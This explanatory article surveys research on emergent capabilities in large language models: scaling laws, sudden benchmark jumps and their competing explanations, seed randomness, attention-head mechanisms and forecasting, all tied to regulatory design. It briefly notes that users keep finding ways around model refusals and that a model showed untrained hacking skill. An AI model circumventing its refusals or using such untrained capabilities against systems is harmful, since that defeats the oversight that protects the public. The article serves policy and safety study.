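# Regulating AI systems whose capabilities emerge unpredictably during training and scaling

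## What an emergent capability is and why it is hard to regulate

An emergent capability is a skill that larger or later AI models have and smaller or earlier ones lack. Lawmakers care about the term because of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers can forecast fairly precisely how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but they know far less about what it will be able to do. A government would want to know about some of the skills that might emerge, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, before the public can use the model.

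Two papers started the policy debate. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described how models progress predictably but gain skills unpredictably. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used this mismatch to argue for new law.

### Training, scaling and loss

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model rather than entering grammar or facts by hand. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how to adjust each parameter so that the token that actually came next gets a higher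 probability.

Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The developer then adds tools, filters and an interface, and deploys the system internally or to customers.

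Pre-training reduces the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

Scaling means making the model larger, giving it more data and spending more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run (counted in FLOP, floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), fitted formulas that link loss to each of these quantities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

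L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot go below with any amount of compute, and A and α are constants estimated from training runs. The exponent α is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11 percent of the loss above the floor, and halving that excess takes roughly a million times the compute. On logarithmic axes the excess loss falls along a nearly straight line, so a developer can fit the line on small, cheap runs and extend it to an expensive one.

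Theorists have several competing explanations for the curve's shape. It is smooth partly because loss averages a vast number of predictions about recipes, court rulings, computer code and everything else in the data, so a sudden improvement on any one kind of text barely changes the result.

The formula also forecasts only pre-training loss, so it leaves out post-training and the effect of letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that gains have come increasingly from these two sources since January 2025.

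### Predictable loss, surprising skills

Ganguli and colleagues, all at the AI company Anthropic, compared predicting a model's performance to predicting the weather. Seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a particular day. Similarly, a model's performance across a broad range of text can improve smoothly while its performance on one task, which is a tiny part of what the model does, jumps or stalls.

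The paper's more original argument is about money. Scaling laws let a company work out in advance what a given improvement in loss will cost. Since lower loss tends to go with better average performance on useful tasks, the investment looks much safer than ordinary speculative research. This predictability attracts funding and speeds up development, even though the developer still can't say what the model it is about to release will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues correctly expected more and more companies to build and deploy such models anyway. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) still uses their framing, organising the problem around "predictability" and "surprise".

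Some capabilities come as a surprise for a second reason, unrelated to a model's size. People can type anything into a language model, so some skills stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for them. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 for their game. Players soon found that with the right inputs they could steer it to any topic, so they could use GPT-3 for general purposes through a product that appeared to be only a game.

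### Three meanings of "emergent"

People use the word for three different things, and much confusion in the policy debate comes from sliding between them.

A model can acquire a skill that nobody trained it for. Ganguli and colleagues took data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked language models to predict who would reoffend, using short descriptions that human volunteers had seen in an earlier experiment. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time. That is not impressive, but neither is the 66 percent achieved by COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm built for the job. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.21 times as often as white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's. The researchers stress that nobody should use a language model this way. Accuracy rose as the models grew, even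 though no one had set out to build a recidivism predictor.

A skill may instead appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version reached 8 percent and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 percent. The larger of these two models is more than 13 times the size of the other, and no model in between was tested. Researchers also dispute how much of such a jump comes from how the test is scored.

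A skill that people already know how to test for may also arrive sooner than they forecast. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has run forecasting competitions with real money on how language models will score on known tests. According to an explainer on emergence from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the forecasts made in 2021 fell far short of what models achieved in 2022. The forecasts made in 2022 for the following year were much better.

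The three can occur separately, as these cases show, and each calls for a different response. A law that only requires developers to declare what they trained a model to do would not cover the recidivism skill. If skills appear abruptly, tests on smaller models are falsely reassuring, and someone has to test the large model. If forecasting fails, even a gradual and intended gain in capability can arrive before safeguards are ready.

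The word also has broader and stricter uses. CSET points out that, in the sense common in the study of complex systems, every ability of a neural network is emergent. Engineers can explain a car by its parts, but they design only a network's simple structure and training algorithm, and its abilities are "discovered, not designed". This is true, and it helps correct the idea that models mysteriously teach themselves, but a definition that covers every ability does not help a regulator single out particular ones.

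Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), by contrast, argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that neither suddenness nor surprise amounts to emergence in the scientific sense, which requires a new and simpler description of the whole, as when fluid dynamics describes a liquid by its bulk properties without tracking molecules. They would reserve the word for skills that go with new compressed representations inside the network. This seems fair as a point about scientific vocabulary, but a regulator does not need to settle it to decide whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

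### Why product law fits badly

Product regulation usually assumes that the maker can list what a product does and then test whether it does that safely. A drug company, for instance, must test a medicine before selling it. Developers of language models have difficulty with both steps.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that general-purpose systems make poor regulatory targets because their many uses share no purpose. The uses share only technical features, such as the size of the model or the compute behind it, which are easy to measure but correspond to no particular harm. The paper warns that rules based on these features tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

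A test can show that a model has a skill, but it can hardly ever show that the model lacks one, since a better prompt might have brought it out. For example, users found after release that asking a model to reason step by step sharply improved its results on mathematical problems without further training. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that nobody can yet give comparable assurances for AI. The report calls the result an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait.

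One option is to regulate how models are used in each sector, such as hospitals, banks and courts, rather than the models themselves. This works when the user is an institution like a hospital. Anderljung and colleagues object that the users who matter most for severe risks are criminals and hostile states, who belong to no regulated sector and whom nobody can identify beforehand. This objection looks decisive for weapons and hacking, but it is much weaker for uses like biased hiring software, where the employer is easy to find.

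Their own argument rests on three problems.

The paper calls the first problem the unexpected capabilities problem: dangerous skills can arise without warning and stay undetected both in development and after release. The paper relies here on abrupt jumps in capability, while admitting that researchers dispute them. But the problem would remain even if every benchmark score rose smoothly, because nobody can test for every possible task, and customers can add skills afterwards by training a model further or connecting it to tools. The paper's view in 2023 was that no released model yet had skills dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Since then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has shown hacking skill that the company had not trained for, which makes the argument much less hypothetical.

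The next problem is keeping a model safe once it is deployed. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. The same skill often has both good and harmful uses, so a developer cannot simply remove it. A developer can also hardly build a safeguard against a skill it does not know the model has.

Proliferation makes both problems harder to fix. Meta announced its model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights (the trained parameters) only to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted them openly. The paper lists several such episodes and notes that they may not be typical. Since then, the cost of building a leading system from scratch has reached hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps most imitators out. But distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has become cheap, and some researchers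 have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples.

### Where a rule can act, and with what tools

Because a dangerous skill may appear at any stage, Anderljung and colleagues want rules to cover a model's whole life.

Before training starts, a government can require developers to run experiments on small versions of the planned model, or to have good security against theft. It can also discourage large leaps, for example by limiting how far a new run may exceed the compute of the biggest model already known to be safe. There are precedents for controls this early. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens have to register. But any judgement made before training depends on forecasting the model's capabilities, and it is doubtful whether this can be done reliably.

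During training, developers save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model, and can test those. A run lasts long enough for this to be worthwhile.

The stage before internal use is the easiest to forget. A company's staff may use a model well before the public hears of it, and thieves can steal it in that period. A rule that applies only from release comes too late to cover this early use or prevent such a theft.

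Before release, developers and outside experts can test the finished model and match the terms of release to what they find. Anderljung and colleagues sketch a scale for this. If a model has no apparent severe risk, the developer releases it without restrictions. If the tests leave serious doubt, the developer monitors the model closely for perhaps a year. If some uses are dangerous, the developer checks who its customers are and restricts further training of the model. At the top of the scale, the developer does not release the model and considers deleting it.

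After release, the developer can repeat a light assessment every few months and withdraw or restrict the model if the assessment finds a worrying capability. If the weights are publicly available for download, nobody can withdraw or restrict the copies people have already made.

Every regulatory regime needs a test for which models it covers. The 2023 paper suggested a possible threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and anyone who can afford that much compute can afford to comply. But algorithms improve every year, so the same amount of compute produces more capable models, and the total excludes compute used to run the model after training.

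Once a model passes the trigger, a government can require tests, disclosure of the test results, or a licence to release (or even train) the model. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest risks and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. The group, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, also worried that licences would entrench the largest companies and that regulators who depend on industry expertise would end up serving industry.

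Cooperation and industrial policy do not require governments to give developers orders. Ganguli and colleagues urged companies to publish how they test their models for harmful behaviour and to agree on good practice. They also wanted governments to pay for computing power so that academics could study large models independently. In 2022 that looked inexpensive, because training a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million, compared with $5 billion for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Training costs have since grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year, and if that continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

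## Sudden jumps in benchmark scores and three explanations of them

Researchers have argued about abruptness more than any other sense of "emergent". On some tests, small models score no better than guessing, and then scores climb steeply as models get larger. Nobody disputes the scores, but researchers disagree about why they jump, and a regulator needs to know why in order to decide which models to test and how. The oldest explanation is that a model must reach a certain scale before it can do the task at all. Sceptics reply that the jump comes from the way researchers score the answers. More recent experiments add chance as an explanation, since two training runs that differ only in their random elements can end with different skills.

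### A threshold of scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Later work either adopts or disputes this definition. Wei and colleagues inferred that nobody can predict such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. Sceptics later challenged this inference, because a skill can be missing from small models and still be predictable to someone who measures the right thing.

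The group, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, collected published results and plotted them against training compute. Many of the results came from few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples into the model's input before asking a new question, without training the model further.

One example is modified arithmetic, a task from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Each question shows five completed calculations and leaves a sixth unfinished. According to MERA, a Russian benchmark that includes the task, the operation differs subtly from ordinary arithmetic, so the model has to learn the new rule from the examples. GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then scores rise sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, in the 13-billion-parameter version. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rise sharply only at about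 10^23 FLOP.

The same pattern appears on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less do no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP do much better. Some techniques also work only in large models. Asking a model to reason step by step beats ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Training on tasks phrased as instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at around 68 billion.

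To see how common such jumps are, two members of the group sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks and stayed near chance before jumping on 67. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these patterns, often because the data were too noisy. The group found no clear rule for which kinds of task jump. Arithmetic tasks had relatively few jumps, although they provided some of the earliest examples. The 45 tasks on which no model beat chance included sudoku and a Python programming challenge, and it is impossible to tell from their flat scores which will improve next.

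The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word is being used. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed building a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same basic design and about eight times the compute, and it beat chance. This case matters to regulators because the people who knew the model best had a plausible theory of why it lacked the skill, yet more scale was enough to produce it.

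Trends can also reverse. On one test, GPT-3 models repeated common human falsehoods more often as they got larger. On a multiple-choice version of that test, DeepMind's smaller Gopher models scored at chance, but the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 percentage points above chance.

Thresholds strengthen the case for testing the large model itself and for limiting how much compute increases at each step, so that each step crosses fewer thresholds. But the thresholds are not fixed. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, although both had more parameters and used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suspect that better data and differences in design explain this. Other researchers soon got instruction-following to work in an 11-billion-parameter model. The compute at which a skill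 first appeared therefore reflects how one model was designed and trained at one time, so it is a poor number to write permanently into a law.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for a better measure of how much a model has learned than its size or training compute. Those are rough guides, because a small model trained on plenty of good text can outperform a large one trained on too little. For example, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA can outscore the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

 

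Du and colleagues therefore plotted scores against pre-training loss. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on varying amounts of text. Every model had the same data mix, basic architecture and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

On all 12 tests, in English and Chinese, models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of about nine, and only then began to improve.

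A little algebra shows how a smooth fall in loss can produce a sharp start in a skill. Let η be the loss at which the skill begins. With the amount of training text fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to data, and L∞ is again the floor. Setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which the skill begins:

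N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Because α is small, the exponent 1/α is large, which makes the critical size very sensitive to the other values. If α is 0.05, narrowing the gap between η and L∞ by 10 percent makes the critical model about eight times larger. Even someone who accepts the whole theory would therefore struggle to predict the critical size.

A more basic difficulty is that the figure of 2.2 came from models that had already crossed it. For a skill that no model has yet, nobody knows η. A regulator also can't simply compare the losses that different companies report, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model on the same public text and adjusting for vocabulary size. A regulator could easily ask for that, though it wouldn't settle how well loss forecasts particular skills.

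### The choice of score

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers turn a model's output into a score, and partly from tests with too few questions. Suppose that the chance p of getting a single token right rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer is n tokens long and the grader accepts it only when every token is right, the chance of a correct answer is about p^n. For an answer of ten tokens:

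| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model's accuracy on each token can rise from 0.5 to 0.8, a big improvement, and the model will still get nearly nine in ten answers wrong. A further rise to 0.95 takes the score from 11 to 60 percent. The model in the top row would probably score zero on a 100-question test, because it gets only about one answer in a thousand right. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is false, but its curve looks much like the published ones.

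The same calculation makes the jump in GPT-3's three-digit addition scores look much less dramatic. If we treat an answer as three independent digits, scores of 8 and 80 percent correspond to getting each digit right about 43 and 93 percent of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, which anyone could query. They gave the models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When they scored answers by exact match, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right, performance improved steadily. With enough additional test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match.

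For other model families, the team had to work from published results. BIG-Bench has 39 preferred scoring methods, but the jumps in an existing hand-labelled set appeared under only four of them. More than 92 percent appeared under two methods, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a full point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and nothing otherwise. When the team rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

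This explanation is convincing for arithmetic but has gaps as a general account. The 92 percent figure would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores, because most jumps would then appear under them whatever the cause. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, criticises another part of the analysis, an automatic search for jumps. The search used an "emergence score", roughly the total change in performance divided by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. The survey describes the cut-off of 100 as notably strict, and a stricter cut-off finds fewer jumps.

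Wei and colleagues had also examined scoring a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss on the correct answers improved even while the ordinary score stayed at chance, which supports the sceptics. But when they rescored three tasks with written answers using measures that give partial credit, the jumps remained.

Du and colleagues found a problem with the Brier evidence. Lower Brier scores are better. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its confidence in one random option averages 1.5, while a model that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75, even though both would be right a quarter of the time. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore show only that larger models are less overconfident. On MMLU and C-Eval, the models did not score better than 0.75 until loss fell below the threshold, and the probability they gave to the correct answer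 began to rise at the same point.

Averages can also hide opposing trends. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. As models grow, performance on hard questions gets worse and then better, while performance on easy questions gets better, then worse, and then steadily better. Early on, the two trends cancel out and the overall score stays flat. *From Approximation to Emergence* seems right to conclude that the choice of metric and the mixing of tasks partly explain many reported jumps, while some jumps reflect real transitions.

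Regulators can take only limited comfort from the sceptics. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer concluded of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." That is plausible for tasks that somebody already measures, but a smoother metric doesn't help people foresee abilities at tasks they haven't thought of.

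Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, likewise found that small models improve in ways that ordinary scoring misses. To see this improvement, an evaluator also needs access to many outputs, or the probabilities behind them, from models of several sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues could query GPT-3 and had LaMDA's outputs through BIG-Bench, but they had no such access to the other model families. A government that wants early warning would have to secure this access from developers, including for small models they never plan to release.

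Sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. If an attack on a computer network takes ten steps and every step must work, raising the success rate on each step from 0.9 to 0.99 turns an attack that usually fails into one that works nine times in ten. The danger can therefore jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. A regulator would want the per-step score for early warning and the all-or-nothing score for deciding how dangerous the model is now.

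### Chance in the training run

Most plots of this kind show one training run for each model size, but training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines things like the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing only the seed produces a different model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined the results of using hundreds of seeds at each size.

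They chose tasks small enough to make this practical. In one, small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. In the other, the models learned to count on sequences of up to 30 items and were then tested on sequences of 60. The team trained 200 models at each size for addition and 250 for counting.

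At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some runs had learned a method that carried over to longer problems, and others had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result flipped suddenly from failure to success. Someone who trains one model at each size will tend to get the most common result, and so will plot a jump. On the counting task, changing only the random seed turned a steep leap into a nearly straight line.

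These experiments do show a threshold, but it is well below the size at which most runs succeed. One-layer models never managed longer additions at any width tested. Highly successful runs suddenly became possible at three layers, and further scale made them more likely.

Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and still found two clusters. Exact-match scoring therefore does not fully explain the clusters.

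They called repeating the experiment on large models from scratch "prohibitively expensive", so they took two open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained each model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10 percent, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25 percent (the level of guessing) or above. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around the level of guessing or better. The larger model reached that level consistently at 10 percent.

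The split at 10 percent remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). But the models' overall training loss had a smooth distribution with one peak across the 80 seeds, so a developer who watched only that loss would not have seen that the runs were dividing.

This is weaker evidence about large models than it may sound. The models scoring near zero mostly failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so they lacked the ability to reply with a valid option, which is very different from a dangerous skill. Resetting the top of a finished model also changes much less than training a new one does.

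Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Three-layer models clustered around 70 percent. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule. The larger models followed a rule more consistently, but which rule they learned depended on the random seed, so two models that performed alike on familiar examples could give opposite results on new ones.

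A single training run is only one sample of what a recipe can produce, so a regulator can infer little from the absence of a skill in it. Suppose a developer trains ten models with the same recipe and none of them shows a certain skill. If the chance of the skill appearing in any one run is q, the chance of ten runs without it is (1 − q)^10, which stays above 5 percent until q reaches about 26 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, the skill could still have up to a 26 percent chance of appearing in the next run. Getting that limit below 1 percent would take about 300 runs without the skill. Nobody trains a frontier model ten times, and after one run without the skill the limit is 95 percent.

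Tests of the finished model are still useful, but it is risky to apply results from one training run to another. This happens when people use a small pilot model to predict how the full-size one will behave, or reuse old test results after retraining a model on corrected data. A rule that requires testing before release should also require new tests after retraining, even if the training setup has barely changed.

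It is less clear how much chance matters in ordinary pre-training. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, an open family of research models, to give ten seeds at each of five sizes. It found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is a reason for caution about generalizing from the more dramatic results on artificial tasks. Still, individual skills can differ across seeds even when broad measures of performance agree closely.

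### What changes inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found such differences in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, again with ten seeds at each of five sizes. The skills were elementary, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers or identifying the person in a sentence to whom an action is done. The team dated each skill to the first saved checkpoint where the model's top prediction for the next token was correct.

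All ten models at the two largest sizes learned to continue the repeated sequence, but some of the smaller models never did. The point in training when models learned this varied by seed and came earlier, on average, in larger models. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. All-or-nothing grading cannot explain this rise, because probability is a continuous measure. However, the checkpoints were up to 1,000 training steps apart, so the rise may have been gradual within that interval.

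The team traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on as it processes each new one. The relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly until the skill appeared, and then had a definite pattern. To continue a repeated sequence, for example, the model needed one head that attends to the previous token and another that copies from the earlier occurrence.

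To test whether these attention patterns cause the skill, Baherwani and colleagues copied them from the first checkpoint that had the skill into the one just before it, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. Changing a small set of attention heads, 16 in the main analysis, recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had nearly everything else the skill required.

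Artificial tasks suggest why those places are hard to find. In one task, a model sees a row of zeros and ones and must calculate each digit of the next row from a few particular digits of the first. A small transformer could always learn this with rows of 8 digits, but almost never did within 10,000 training steps with rows of 32. In a related task with rows of 512 cells, no model made progress until the team biased the attention heads towards the right cells, and then the models learned immediately. Models with more heads did better, probably because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. That would help explain why larger models acquire skills earlier and more reliably.

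A model's design, as well as its size, affects how quickly it learns a skill. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that replaces attention with a fixed learned mixing of positions, learned the task with rows of digits about ten times faster than a transformer, although it did worse on the other task. A change of architecture could therefore make a skill appear earlier without any increase in compute, and a compute threshold would not detect it.

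The transplant cannot serve as an early warning, because it uses patterns from a later checkpoint that already has the skill. But it does show that a model can fail a test when a little more training would let it pass. Clean results from the middle of a training run may therefore go out of date quickly. The same could be true of a released model that customers can train further, though nobody tested that here.

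In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Howe, an independent researcher, built an early warning from a similar mechanism. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds and tracked the attention head that attends to the previous token, which forms before the model can copy from repeated text. The head crossed a set threshold a median of 975 steps before the copying skill appeared, or about 15 percent of the run, and it predicted almost perfectly which models would gain the skill sooner. Overall training loss ranked the models just as well but gave only about 50 steps' notice, when the jump was already under way. Howe then fixed the prediction rule before testing it on new runs in two new settings, and the skill appeared within the predicted window in 19 of 20 runs.

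Howe also tried to make the rule fail by using an artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful for a different reason. It gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the copying skill could not develop. Adding a second signal, the first faint signs of copying in the model's output, removed the false alarms. The method depends on knowing how a skill works inside the network, and Howe claims only that it works for small models and skills with known precursors. A regulator who wanted such an alarm for hacking or weapons advice would first need someone to identify the parts of the network that produce those skills.

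All the experiments with many seeds use small models. The largest that Zhao and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, and the Pythia models were smaller still. Success became more common as these models grew, so chance may hardly matter for simple skills in frontier models. It might still matter for skills that frontier models can barely manage, which would worry a regulator most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable jumps in capability are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Measuring the role of chance directly would require training a frontier model many times, at hundreds of millions of dollars a run.

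## Using a model's prediction error to forecast what it can do

Training a frontier model is too expensive to repeat many times, so developers try to forecast the result of the one big run from smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. The company trained a series of small models in the same way as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and measured their loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a scaling law to the results and, shortly after GPT-4's training began, used it to predict the final loss very accurately.

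OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's coding skill on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a model passes by writing a program that works. The small models used for this forecast had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, a score that improves even when a model goes from solving a problem once in a thousand tries to once in a hundred. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

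This method works only if small models succeed often enough to estimate their pass rate. Regulators would most like forecasts of skills that no existing model has, but there is no trend to extend for those skills.

The same report included a task, called "hindsight neglect", on which OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they grew. In each question, a person takes a bet with bad odds and wins, or one with good odds and loses, and the model has to say whether taking the bet was the right decision. GPT-4 answered nearly all of the questions correctly.

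### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

A tester computes a model's loss by comparing its predictions with real text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50 percent gives 0.69, and 10 percent gives 2.30. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in the text.

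A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 to about 6.7. A model whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 may have become slightly better at everything or much better at chemistry, and the average loss can be the same in either case.

To forecast a skill, researchers therefore usually fit a second curve. They first predict the big model's loss from its compute. Then they plot small models' scores on a task against those models' losses, fit a formula, and insert the predicted loss. In the best case, the formula looks like this:

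y = a · exp(c · x) + b

Here y is the task score, x is the model's prediction error on text it has not seen, and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate for each task.

Forecasters predict loss first and then use it to predict scores, because scores often track model size or compute only loosely. Du and colleagues found that loss predicted scores more consistently, but all their models were trained on the same mix of data. Small errors in the predicted loss can also produce large errors in the predicted score. If a score climbs from 10 to 90 percent while loss falls by 0.1, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by about 16 points, and by more where the curve is steepest.

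### How often the forecasts work

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) closely followed such a formula. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to classify.

The choice of text for measuring loss can even reverse which models do better at a given loss. In the earlier study, researchers trained some models on a text collection called C4 and others on one called RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models did better than the C4 models at the same loss when loss was measured on C4 text, but worse when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages.

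Small changes in the experiment can also affect the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research projects had both used, and the trends looked different on three of them. On one of the three, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge called CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean curve in one project but changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer options.

The 39 percent figure describes one set of tasks in one study, so it should not be read as the chance that a forecast for a frontier model comes true. Some failures also have ordinary causes. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome these problems. Even so, their result means that forecasters have to show that the trend holds for the particular task and training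 setup.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) is more encouraging for forecasters. The researchers used public models instead of training their own. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and looked for a few underlying quantities that could account for most of the differences between models. One quantity, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation. Adding two more, which mostly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97 percent.

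They then linked these quantities to harder tasks and to compute:

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β · S + α

S ≈ θ · log C + ν

E is the error rate on the hard task, S is the underlying capabilities, and C is training compute. The function σ⁻¹ straightens an S-shaped curve into a line. The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more capability out of the same compute, while α and β are the same for all families.

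With this method, performance on several tasks that other researchers had called emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves. Ruan and colleagues could predict the rise using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, using a curve fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5.

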